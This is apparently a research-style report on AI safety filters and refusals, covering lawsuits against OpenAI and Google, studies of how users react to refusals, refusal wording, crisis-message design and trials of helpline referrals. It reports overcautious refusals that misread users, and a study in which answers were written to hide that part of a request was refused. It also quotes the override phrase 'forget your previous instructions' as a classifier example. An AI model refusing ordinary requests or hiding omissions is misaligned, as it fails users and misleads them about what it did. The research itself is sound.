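A woman suing OpenAI anonymously in San Francisco alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while he stalked her. She says that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account in August 2025 for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and closed it. The next day, she alleges, a human reviewer decided that the closure was a mistake and restored his access without restrictions or a warning. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. She sued a day later. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep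 the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs.

If her account is accurate, the reviewer thought the flag was a false positive. Human review is meant to correct such mistakes, and the developers of the blocked health products would have welcomed more of it. But reviewers make mistakes too, and restoring access to someone dangerous is far worse than making an honest user wait another day. A reviewer can reduce this risk by reading more of the conversation before reversing a serious flag, although this reduces the user's privacy.

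In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make when a company's own system has flagged the user, so a weaker filter might perversely help a company deny that it knew.

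### Where the lawsuits stand

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raine case. One judge can now handle the shared questions, and later cases can join.

A separate federal case concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in the deaths of a man and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case or pause it while state courts hear related claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about which court should hear the claims and doesn't indicate whether they are true.

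Nine state governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the cases. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also argue that users can easily bypass some of its guardrails. The states treat the filter as evidence that OpenAI broke its promise of safety, so the cases depend on what OpenAI told parents as well as on what the filter did.

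Five private cases were filed in the same week, including one about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

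A self-harm classifier would probably not give either word a high score. The Raine family says OpenAI had hundreds of warnings. If the Habib family's account is right, some of the harmful conversation may have contained nothing a filter would recognise, so a message shown after a block could not have helped there.

Google faces similar claims. In March 2026, the family of a man who died by suicide after conversations with Gemini sued the company. A month later, Google changed what distressed users see, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026). Gemini now offers a one-touch link to a crisis hotline that stays visible for the whole conversation, whereas a helpline number inside an answer scrolls out of sight.

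On 1 December 2026, the families' cases against OpenAI were still before the San Francisco court, which had not decided whether the company was liable for any of the deaths.

### How far the evidence goes

The forum posts are good evidence that these blocks happen. Müller and Rota both give the exact words that Azure blocked, so another customer could test them, and Microsoft's support staff accepted that such phrases can trigger the filter by mistake. However, nobody independent checked any of the posts, and the moderators who replied had apparently not examined the blocked requests. The posts are also poor evidence of how often blocks happen, because people post on a support forum when something has gone wrong, and a clinic whose notes pass through the filter has no reason to write.

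The evidence of harm to users is weaker still. All the blocked-use reports come from developers, and none includes a first-hand account from a survivor, patient or caller. Darcy describes survivors' distress second-hand, and he had a business at stake when he wrote. He may well be right about what they went through, but his posts can't show how many people gave up, tried again or found help elsewhere.

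Silent errors are probably under-reported. Rota and Müller knew that a filter had acted, but the engineering firm's staff saw only a broken stream. A member of the public who gets a blank reply will usually blame the app or the internet connection, and won't post on a forum about a filter they don't know exists.

Lawsuits contain more detail, but both sides choose the passages that support their case. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an interest in saying so, but the request is reasonable, because the transcripts, internal records and sworn testimony that come out later are much better evidence than either side's first filing.

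Hindsight also makes an earlier flag look like an obvious warning after a death or a shooting. Judging whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025 requires knowing how many other accounts it flagged for similar reasons and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. If there were 10,000 such accounts and one attacker, a rule of always calling the police would have sent officers to 9,999 people who hurt no one. If there were only 20 accounts, the call would be much easier to justify. The news reports don't give these figures.

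The two failures also can't be compared by counting cases. By Bond's count, people had filed more than 30 lawsuits over harm to chatbot users before September 2026, but none of the wrongful blocks described here led to one. This is partly because the harms differ in severity. A family can sue over a death, while a clinic whose note is blocked has a reason to change supplier. Successes are even less likely to be recorded, because someone who reads a crisis message and calls a helpline has nothing to complain about, and a user may never know that a filter stopped a dangerous answer.

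The providers could fill much of this gap, because they know how many requests they block and can have people review a sample. Anthropic already measures false positives by category. But no company's reply in these cases included a count of wrongful blocks, and none of these providers appears to publish regular counts from live use. The most useful figures would be separate error rates for subjects such as psychiatric notes and vaccine questions.

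## How people react to a refusal

Developers whose products ran into filters could mostly only guess how their users felt, but several research teams have asked users directly. The teams studied written refusals, most of which probably came from the main model. Users can't tell these from the messages that developers write for blocked responses, so the findings should apply to those messages too. The findings are a weaker guide to reactions to blank screens and error codes, which none of the teams tested.

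### Five answers to one question

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared a brief denial that gave no reason with three longer styles, called factual, diverting and opinionated. One of its two studies covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other requests that the model's policies rule out. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which steers the user towards something related.

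*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range. Each of the 480 American participants used four simulated chatbots and rated eight answers, 3,840 in all. Every question came with a reason for asking it. For "What are some effective ways to create fire without matches?", the reason was either a camping trip or a plan to burn evidence of a crime. Some participants got full answers to their harmless questions and refusals to their malicious ones, and the rest got the reverse.

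The team had GPT-4o write five kinds of answer to each question in advance. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the team's estimates.

| Response | What the user gets | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything they asked for | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | General information, vague on purpose, with no mention of a refusal | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
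| Explained refusal | A refusal and the reason for it | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | A refusal and some related, safer information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | A short sentence such as "I can't answer that" | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

The team added the partial answer, which it calls partial compliance, to the styles that Wester and colleagues had studied. The sample text begins "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions" but doesn't name any of them.

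Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and a partial answer by 1.41, so the partial answer avoided about 60% of the drop. Frustration, helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again followed much the same pattern. Adding a reason to a flat refusal raised its transparency rating by a point and a half but satisfaction by only three quarters of a point, presumably because people who wanted to know how to light a fire still had no answer.

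Participants' assigned motives made almost no difference to their ratings. How well the answer matched their expectations mattered far more, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting intent. That conclusion probably goes too far. Someone who has just rated an answer as matching their expectations will almost inevitably call it satisfactory too, because the two questions are so similar. The participants were also acting, so a person who only imagined burning evidence lost nothing when the chatbot refused, and the team couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles. The team's own more detailed analysis found that people in malicious roles reacted worse to refusals than people in harmless ones.

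### How models word their refusals

By default, models seldom give the partial answers that these participants preferred. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that partial answers were rarer than other kinds of refusal. Training may be one cause. Developers use reward models, which are programs that score answers, to train language models to produce high-scoring answers, and the reward models in the study often gave partial answers the lowest scores.

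In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a closer look at how refusals are worded, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Across the 3,200 responses, the models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases and declined in 77%. The other 2% were API errors, returned because a safety filter had blocked the request. Li and colleagues call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal", since the model doesn't word it, and they exclude these cases from the rest of their analysis.

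Of the worded refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request might do, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. The reason given affects who seems to be at fault. "I can't help with that because it's wrong" implies that the user was wrong to ask, whereas "My guidelines don't allow this" attributes the refusal to the system's limits.

This matters most when the request is about self-harm. About 40% of refusals in that category took what the team calls a negative stance, presenting the request or the intention behind it as wrong. People who want to hurt themselves often feel ashamed already, and under clinical guidance, professionals should not judge them. A chatbot that adds a moral reason to its refusal may make the shame worse.

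Self-harm refusals were still the least judgmental and most sympathetic among the five topic groups the team compared. The definition of "judgmental" is also broad, because calling an act harmful can count as well as calling it immoral. A classifier had labelled all the requests unsafe, so they don't represent everyone who mentions self-harm to a chatbot. GPT-5.5 did most of the labelling, and it agreed with human coders about negative stance in 91% of the refusals used to check it.

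Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Users may not have lost much, since a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but that would be wrong" still reprimands them. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to escalate the exchange despite opening with an apology.

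Sympathetic refusals can also backfire. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional for anyone with thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern implies an accusation, because it treats the request as a symptom. A developer who shows the same caring message after every block could easily make this mistake, for example by advising a crime novelist to seek mental health care.

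Li and colleagues studied only the models' words and did not ask anyone how the refusals felt. The best evidence on that comes from interviews.

### Refusals to people in distress

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people in the United States, 32 of whom used language models for mental health support and 21 of whom were mental health professionals or support workers. The team then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the users had received a refusal, so the survey also asked everyone to rate written examples from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

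The professionals gave the refusals an average of 4.07 and the users 3.64. Both averages are close to the midpoint of 4, and in a sample this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants thought the refusals would do more good in the long term (4.07) than in the first few hours (3.49). The examples came mostly from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe a bad experience than a good one, so a more representative selection might have scored higher.

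The interviews are more informative than the averages. Tang and colleagues divide a refusal into five phases: what the person expects beforehand, what triggers the refusal, how the message sounds, where it directs the person to go next, and what happens afterwards.

Users' expectations come partly from outside the product. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talk to chatbots as characters, and his friends had described wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, and when it stopped discussing something with him, he was angry and sad and felt that he was "losing a friend". Users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early on. One professional compared this to telling every new patient when she would have to break confidentiality to keep them safe.

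In the trigger phase, users were often hurt that the chatbot had misread them. One user remarked that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, was thinking about ways to use a prayer and got the reply "I can't break curses for you." Neither had asked for medical advice or for a curse to be broken. The first user no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared.

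A clinician in doubt would ask a question. One clinician described assessing suicidal thoughts by asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and becoming more concerned with each answer. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't assess risk this way. In the wellbeing app, "I keep thinking about hurting myself" may be the start of such a conversation, and a block ends it before anyone has asked about a plan.

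Confusing self-injury with suicide is a particularly common mistake. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of self-injury without suicidal intent, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves. Several described self-injury as a way to cope that kept them from doing something worse. One had lied on every mental health questionnaire because the forms always grouped self-injury with suicidal thoughts.

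Some of these teenagers used chatbots rather than telling an adult because they feared that a therapist would have to inform their parents. But one had tried several chatbots made for therapy and found that they wouldn't continue once self-injury came up, "and sometimes I need to talk about it." Safety filters may also fail to separate self-injury from suicide. Microsoft's severity levels, for example, describe the two together, so an app that receives only the category could answer a teenager's question about urges to self-injure with a message about suicide.

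The users Tang and colleagues interviewed distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones that change the subject. Both could feel like a sudden loss of support. One woman felt ashamed the first time she got a hard refusal, because it seemed to imply that she had brought up something improper. She preferred the reply from Replika, a companion chatbot, that it was still learning how to talk about the topic, which put the blame on the app's limits.

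*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), an earlier study, also describes people feeling rejected. It is based on interviews with 19 people from eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most had found the chatbots helpful, and some called the effect life-changing, but a majority had also had a safety message disrupt a supportive conversation. An 18-year-old said that when you show strong emotion and the chatbot rejects you, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A 25-year-old man didn't understand why his message had been flagged, and afterwards avoided anything that might trigger another flag.

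That last reaction should worry developers of crisis tools, because if people learn to leave out the words that cause a block, the filter detects less risk even though they are in just as much danger.

Reactions to the referral, the fourth phase, depended on what help people could reach. The man who had lost his "friend" later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. The woman who preferred Replika's wording worried that calling 988, the American crisis line, could bring the police to her door for a welfare check. She is also disabled, and suggestions such as a walk outside could make her distress worse. In the interviews by Siddals and colleagues, a 24-year-old with depression told the chatbot that she had already called her local crisis line and that it hadn't helped. The chatbot kept referring her to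 professionals until she persuaded it to continue.

The professionals still mostly favoured referral. They didn't trust a chatbot to judge someone's state of mind, and thought a bad answer was a greater risk than a hurtful refusal. But one said that a bare crisis number could feel as if the AI "is hanging up on them". She suggested asking the person whether they would rather call or text a crisis line, because making even a small choice reminds people that they can act.

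In the fifth phase, people reacted differently. One accepted that the chatbot was only trying to be safe but said, "I still felt like nobody could help me." Another moved from ChatGPT to Gemini, which gave at least some guidance. A psychologist said that her patients also get upset when she has to report that they are in danger, but she can see them again and rebuild their trust. Chatbots usually don't try to rebuild trust after refusing.

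These interviews show what a refusal can feel like, but not how often it feels that way. Most of Siddals and colleagues' volunteers were well educated and had milder conditions, and the volunteers were probably more positive about chatbots than average. Ramirez and colleagues excluded teenagers at severe risk of suicide, and only began asking every participant about AI after about a third had enrolled. The interviews therefore leave out most of the people for whom a block matters most.

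### The hypothesis of secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for what several of these people describe, which is the psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. They call it secondary because it comes from the protective measure rather than from the original problem.

Ni and Yang argue that people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and that warm replies make them feel safe. In their account, when a safety rule takes effect and the replies become scripted, the person can explain the change only by assuming they did something wrong. They feel abandoned or ashamed, and may become less willing to seek help from anyone. Ni and Yang take this reasoning from psychotherapy, where a therapist who ends treatment without preparing the patient is considered to have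 abandoned them.

They acknowledge that a chatbot is not a therapist. It has made no agreement with the user and has no professional duties. But their argument requires only that the user feel a bond, as the man who felt he was losing a friend clearly did.

Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis to test. Their main example is one anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The interviews give much stronger support to the claim that people feel rejected than to the claim that the rejection does lasting damage. Filters also interrupt people who are already in distress, and those people would probably be doing worse than other users the next day even if the refusal had no effect. Ni and Yang accept that researchers will have to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the earlier distress.

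They propose replacing the sudden stop with a series of steps called the "Compassionate Completion Standard". The chatbot explains its limits as soon as it detects that someone wants emotional support. If the person later says something risky, the chatbot slows the conversation down, acknowledges the feeling, and explains in plain language that a safety rule may limit the topic. It then offers two to four choices, such as a calming exercise, help with a message to a trusted person, or a plan for calling a helpline. It takes responsibility for the limit, with words like "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Finally, it helps plan the next step, checks that the plan suits the person, and tells them they can come back.

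The people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted much of this too: early explanation, no blame, and a choice of help. To offer it when a classifier gives a high score, however, the app would have to change course instead of cutting the text, or hand the conversation to something else.

The proposal also has risks. It takes many turns, and every turn is another chance for the model to write something harmful. Ni and Yang want randomised trials to check whether the steps prolong dangerous conversations. Some of their sample lines might also strengthen the bond that makes refusals painful. In one, the chatbot suggests taking a step together "within what's safe for both of us", as if it were in danger too. This conflicts with their recommendation that companies tell users how unreliable simulated empathy is.

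The article discloses that Ni founded a company that explores the use of AI in education and mental health. The article doesn't promote a product, but someone without a stake in the idea should run the trials.

### Why people disagree about vague answers

The woman who liked Replika's wording preferred hard refusals to soft ones, which seems to contradict the ratings. A hard refusal was "easy to identify", so she knew that something she had written had set off the system. Soft refusals use stock phrases inside paragraphs that appear to continue the conversation. She called them "camouflaged" and could no longer tell which parts came from the voice she trusted.

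One interview can't outweigh a study of 480 participants, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The woman interviewed thought soft refusals might feel gentler to people who are new to chatbots, and the rating study put its participants in a newcomer's position. They saw each type of refusal once, in conversations one question long, so they couldn't learn to recognize a vague answer. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has hundreds of chances to learn this, and may come to doubt the genuine answers as well.

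Repetition could also change how people rate other styles. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to how often users encounter refusals. A message that seems kind at first may be infuriating by the fifth time, particularly if an app shows the same one for every block.

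A deeper problem with the ratings is that participants liked full answers best whatever their motive, so a company relying only on these ratings would turn the filter off.

The study doesn't show that people enjoy receiving dangerous instructions, because the questions were ordinary and the team had screened every answer for harmful content. In one malicious scenario, the participant was writing a speech against vaccines and asked how vaccines work. A full answer to that question is harmless.

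But it does show that satisfaction rises with the amount of help people get. Safety filters exist for cases where giving people what they want would hurt them or someone else. A person in crisis who asks about methods of suicide may well hate every safe reply. The man who was furious with ChatGPT for refusing him, and later thought it was right, would have rated it very differently at those two times.

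User preference is best used to choose between responses that are already safe enough. Among those, the evidence against the flat refusal is strong. Wester and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both found that people disliked it most, and nothing in the interviews suggests that its brevity protects anyone. Choosing between an explained refusal and a partial answer is harder, because the most popular kind of partial answer is popular partly because of what it hides.

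### The honesty of a vague answer

This kind of partial answer may contain no false sentences, but Zheng and colleagues describe it as "creating an illusion of compliance". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that part of the request had been refused, so that the user wouldn't notice the refusal.

There are reasons to give vague answers. People do it constantly, and Zheng and colleagues cite research describing it as a form of politeness. Someone asked for an opinion on a friend's bad novel may talk at length about how hard novels are to write, which shames nobody and lets the conversation continue. A vague answer also reveals less to someone testing a filter's limits.

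The comparison with politeness is imperfect because a friend can hear the hesitation and knows what it means, whereas a chatbot's vague answer has the same confident tone as its complete ones. Users therefore have good reason to think the vague answer is all there is to know. With a blank output, people can at least see that they haven't received an answer.

A vague answer to a health question can be more dangerous than a clear refusal. Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together and is told that interactions depend on many factors, including dose and general health. They may well conclude that there is no special danger and take both. A refusal such as "I can't advise on that combination, so please ask a pharmacist" would protect them better, even though it would annoy them more.

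Participants rated vague answers about as transparent as explained refusals, 4.41 against 4.25. But they were rating how transparent the response seemed, and nobody had told them that the vague answers left something out on purpose. An answer that hid the omission well would also score high, so the ratings don't show whether vague answers are actually transparent.

An app should tell people that something is missing from a response if knowing this would change what they do. It nearly always would for someone deciding about a medicine, or about what to do tonight while having thoughts of self-harm. Someone collecting classic jokes usually wouldn't act differently, and a slightly short list does little harm.

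Instead of refusing outright, a model can give the safe part of an answer and add one sentence about the rest, such as "I've left out specific doses." OpenAI's example of a safe completion about fireworks, in which the model explains why it can't fully comply, is closer to this than to an answer that hides what it leaves out.

Zheng and colleagues did not test a partial answer that tells the user it is partial. The closest response they tested was redirection, which scored 2.78 for satisfaction against 4.11 for the vague answer. But redirection refuses openly and also gives less information on the actual question, and either could explain the lower score. If people mainly disliked the open refusal, an app would lose a lot of goodwill by adding a sentence to say that its answer is partial. It would lose very little if they mainly missed the information. A simple test would be to show people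 the same partial answer with and without that sentence.

A refusal message also has to be true. Users liked Replika's "still learning" because it didn't blame them, but a chatbot isn't learning to discuss a topic that its company has decided to block. "This app isn't able to discuss methods of self-harm" also attributes the limit to the app, and it doesn't mislead anyone.

### Outcomes that nobody measured

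None of these studies followed people to see whether a refusal changed what they did later, such as calling a helpline, seeing a doctor, telling a friend or hurting themselves. Zheng and colleagues collected their ratings immediately after each answer. The long-term ratings in the survey by Tang and colleagues were participants' judgments about written examples, not follow-up data. Trials of crisis messages are a better place to look for such effects.

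The closest evidence on how people react to a refusal comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, in which Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked people who had used conversational AI during a mental health crisis what they did next. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", didn't call and went to sleep. 16% of respondents said they had simply gone to sleep after talking to an AI.

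Ajmani and colleagues count going to sleep as a modest success. It is less useful than getting help, but it means the person did not act on thoughts of suicide or self-injury that night. Someone can resent the advice, ignore it and still be safe in the morning, so anger at a message is a poor guide to its effect. However, the study had no comparison group, so these people might have gone to sleep whatever the chatbot had written. People who came to serious harm are also less likely to answer a survey.

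The research also lacks a comparison with the unfiltered answer. A refusal that leaves someone feeling rejected may still be far better than the answer the filter blocked, as the Raine family's allegations suggest. It may also be worse, if the blocked answer was careful and sympathetic. Researchers can't tell which is the case by asking people how a refusal felt, because those people never see the blocked answer. Researchers could have clinicians compare blocked answers with the messages that replaced them, if companies were willing to share both.

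The studies also don't measure how many people switch to another chatbot. The user who switched to Gemini chose another large company's product, which has its own safeguards. Others might choose a chatbot with none, and a strict filter would then improve the first company's record without making its former users any safer.

The studies also don't establish whether people who get a blank response after writing about self-harm feel the same rejection, since the people interviewed knew they had been refused.

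## Prewritten safe messages and whether they lead to help

A templated safe completion shows everyone in the same situation the same prewritten words, so researchers can test those words on hundreds of people and count how many contact a crisis service. At least two teams have run such trials, with different results.

### How the app chooses a message

After the system picks a message based on the classifier's category, it uses the user's country and age to choose which services to list. A company with ten categories and separate wording for adults and teenagers needs 20 messages in each language. If it operates in 50 countries, it can keep 50 lists of services and insert the right one, which is much easier than maintaining 1,000 complete messages.

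The app therefore has to know roughly where the user is. For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, Hart tested chatbots while in London. Those from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all work out the location when asked, while Grok and DeepSeek claimed to have no access to it. An app without access to the user's location can ask for it, and the experts Hart interviewed wanted it to do so before giving any hotline number.

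Age is harder to establish. Replika asks new users to choose an age range, but *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) points out that children can simply choose an older one. A message for adults should therefore also be safe for a 14-year-old to read.

After the message appears, the conversation can end, pause or continue. Tess, a mental health chatbot, gave people in crisis the numbers for a suicide hotline, a text line and 911, then encouraged them to end the chat and seek professional help, according to the review *Persuasive chatbot-based interventions for depression*. If the conversation pauses, the person has to tap a button or answer a question before going on. If it continues, they can just type the next message.

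Continuing the conversation after a safe message is risky if the app doesn't keep track of why it showed the message. Futurism, a technology news site, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by posing as a suicidal customer. In one conversation, Rufus declined to help and gave the correct American crisis number, 988. The tester then asked for Amazon's "strongest ropes", and Rufus linked to several. After Futurism contacted Amazon, Rufus began declining questions about ropes that followed messages about suicide, but it still answered questions about other possibly dangerous products. A list of forbidden products will always have gaps, so it would be safer for the app to keep the flag and filter more strictly for the rest of the conversation.

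### Block messages, cards and search boxes

Some filtering services let developers write the safe message in advance. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a cloud filtering service, developers write one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers. Amazon returns the relevant message in place of the answer, so even an app that never checks for blocks has something to display.

This prevents blank screens, but the same two messages cover every kind of content the guardrail blocks. "Sorry, I can't answer that" is a generic refusal, while a helpline message would also be shown to people who asked about malware. To match the message to the topic, the app has to read the details of the block and substitute its own text.

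A crisis card is a separate panel that appears beside the conversation, like the banner on Claude.ai or Gemini's one-touch link. The card can conflict with the model's reply. When Hart retested Ash, a mental health support app, the model still recommended the American 988 line to a user in London, while a pop-up box offered services that worked in Britain.

Search engines and social networks used prewritten help messages before chatbots did. Google, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok direct people who seem to be at risk to local services, such as the Samaritans in the UK and Ireland. In search, the message usually appears above the results and leaves them in place. A student looking for suicide statistics can scroll past it, so a false positive does very little harm. If a chatbot makes the same mistake and shows the message instead of its answer, the student doesn't get the statistics.

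However, a card doesn't remove harmful content from the response. Axios' *Study* (2026), an article about research on chatbots and suicide risk, reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. A model may urge someone to seek support while also helping with practical preparations for death. Replacing the whole answer with a template prevents this mix.

### A trial of generated text behind filters

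Woebot is a chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of it over two weeks in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 79 American adults to a version that followed fixed rules and 81 to one in which OpenAI models, hosted on Azure, wrote parts of the conversation.

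In the generative version, each message passed several checks before a reply appeared:

1. A classifier looked for concerning language, which the team defined as a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of this kind. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the user could open a prewritten list of helplines.
2. A second classifier looked for off-topic messages, such as gibberish or "forget your previous instructions". The app steered these users back to the exercise.
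3. The model's own instructions told it not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. If it couldn't answer, it was to write "Sorry, let's try again" and repeat its question.
4. Azure's filter checked both the prompt and the reply, and a final set of rules checked the reply's format and looked for banned words.

After the trial, team members read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Four replies were still undesirable. Three were in Spanish, after the user had written in Spanish. The fourth replied to someone who felt "hungover" and had the problem of associating drinking with "having a good time and creating memories".

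This is a good result for a small trial, but it can't rule out rare failures. With no failures in 2,207 replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 740, by the usual statistical rule, which assumes the replies were independent. At that rate, a service that sent a million replies a day would break its rules more than 1,300 times daily.

Satisfaction was almost the same in the two groups, at 23.5 for the generative version and 24 for the fixed one on a scale from 8 to 32. The generative version was better at reflecting people's problems back to them. Users confirmed that it had understood them 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the fixed version. Prewritten text has a disadvantage here because its author can't know what the person will write.

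The trial provides much less evidence about crises. The team excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. The classifier still flagged at least one message from roughly a fifth of the generative group and a sixth of the other group. Both groups got the same helpline option, and the team didn't measure whether anyone used it. The definition of concerning language was also narrow, so a message like "I keep thinking about hurting myself", which describes a thought without a clear intent, might have gone straight to the model.

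Everyone on the trial team worked for Woebot Health, including the people who judged the replies. The team describes the trial as exploratory and recruited too few people to establish differences between the groups.

### Do people contact the services?

In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock reported a much more direct test in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. It took place on Koko, an anonymous app where people describe stressful situations and other users reply. A classifier checked every post for signs of serious, imminent danger. If its confidence was 0.95 or lower, three trained moderators reviewed the post, on average within about 77 seconds.

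Koko randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two groups as they joined in August and September 2017. The trial's sample was the 1,580 people who wrote a post that the system classified as a crisis, with 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group.

Everyone in the sample saw a list of crisis services for their country and type of problem. An American with an eating disorder, for example, was referred to the National Eating Disorders Association. The control group then carried on using the app, while the treatment group got one more question: "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"

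Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose from several reasons for not using the services, and each reason opened a short reply. The most common reason was "I just want to chat", which 53.1% chose. Not wanting the police called was second, at 42.5%, followed by thoughts that felt too intense, distrust of professionals and not having a phone. People who didn't want the police called were told that less than 1% of calls to lifelines lead to an emergency visit.

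Some hours later, Koko asked people whether they had tried any of the services. In the treatment group 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is a relative increase of 23%, or one extra person using a service for every 11 who got the treatment. But only 652 of the 1,580 people answered. If none of the others had used a service, the rates would fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23 who got the treatment.

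A few added sentences that persuade one person in 11, or even one in 23, are well worth including because they are so easy to send. However, both groups in the trial saw a list of services, so it measured only what the extra question and replies added. We don't know how many people would have sought help without the list. Participants also reported their own use of the services, and Morris co-founded Koko.

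About a third of the sample didn't accept that they were in crisis. Roughly half of these people told Koko that it had misclassified them, and the rest had written about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up, 41% of the people who reported a misclassification and 48% of those who had written about someone else had used a crisis service. Some may have denied a crisis because they feared what would happen next. An app should let people correct its classification and still show them the helpline afterward.

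It is unclear which part of the treatment worked. People who read replies to more of the listed reasons were no more likely to use a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that asking people how likely they were to seek help may have caused some of the effect.

A later Dutch trial fits this explanation. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt (2024) adapted the Koko idea for the website of 113, the Dutch national helpline. A self-test had shown that the participants had severe suicidal thoughts, but they had little inclination to contact the helpline. Of the 1,222 participants, 772 finished the trial.

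Both groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. One group then got a message about that reason, with quotes from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. The other group got general advice. At the end, everyone could choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

Of the people who read the tailored message, 33.1% pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did make people feel slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, at 2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale.

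On Koko, only the treatment group had to think about whether they would seek help, whereas in the Dutch trial both groups did. The groups differed on Koko but not in the Dutch trial, which would be expected if the question matters more than the reply. Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. The Dutch trial counted an immediate click, while Koko asked people what they had done over several hours, and the Dutch participants were already on a helpline's website.

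About a third of each Dutch group pressed the helpline button, although all the participants had started out reluctant. Ordinarily, fewer than 10% of people who take the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The comparison isn't fair because the trial's volunteers may have been more willing than most, but it suggests that a question followed by a clear choice of two buttons is worth testing against a paragraph of advice.

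Neither trial measured whether people were safer after they made contact. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* cites research on a national helpline in which almost 70% of chat users found the service helpful and 45% felt less suicidal afterwards. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, an August 2026 review, reports that text-based crisis services appear to reduce young people's distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence to know whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

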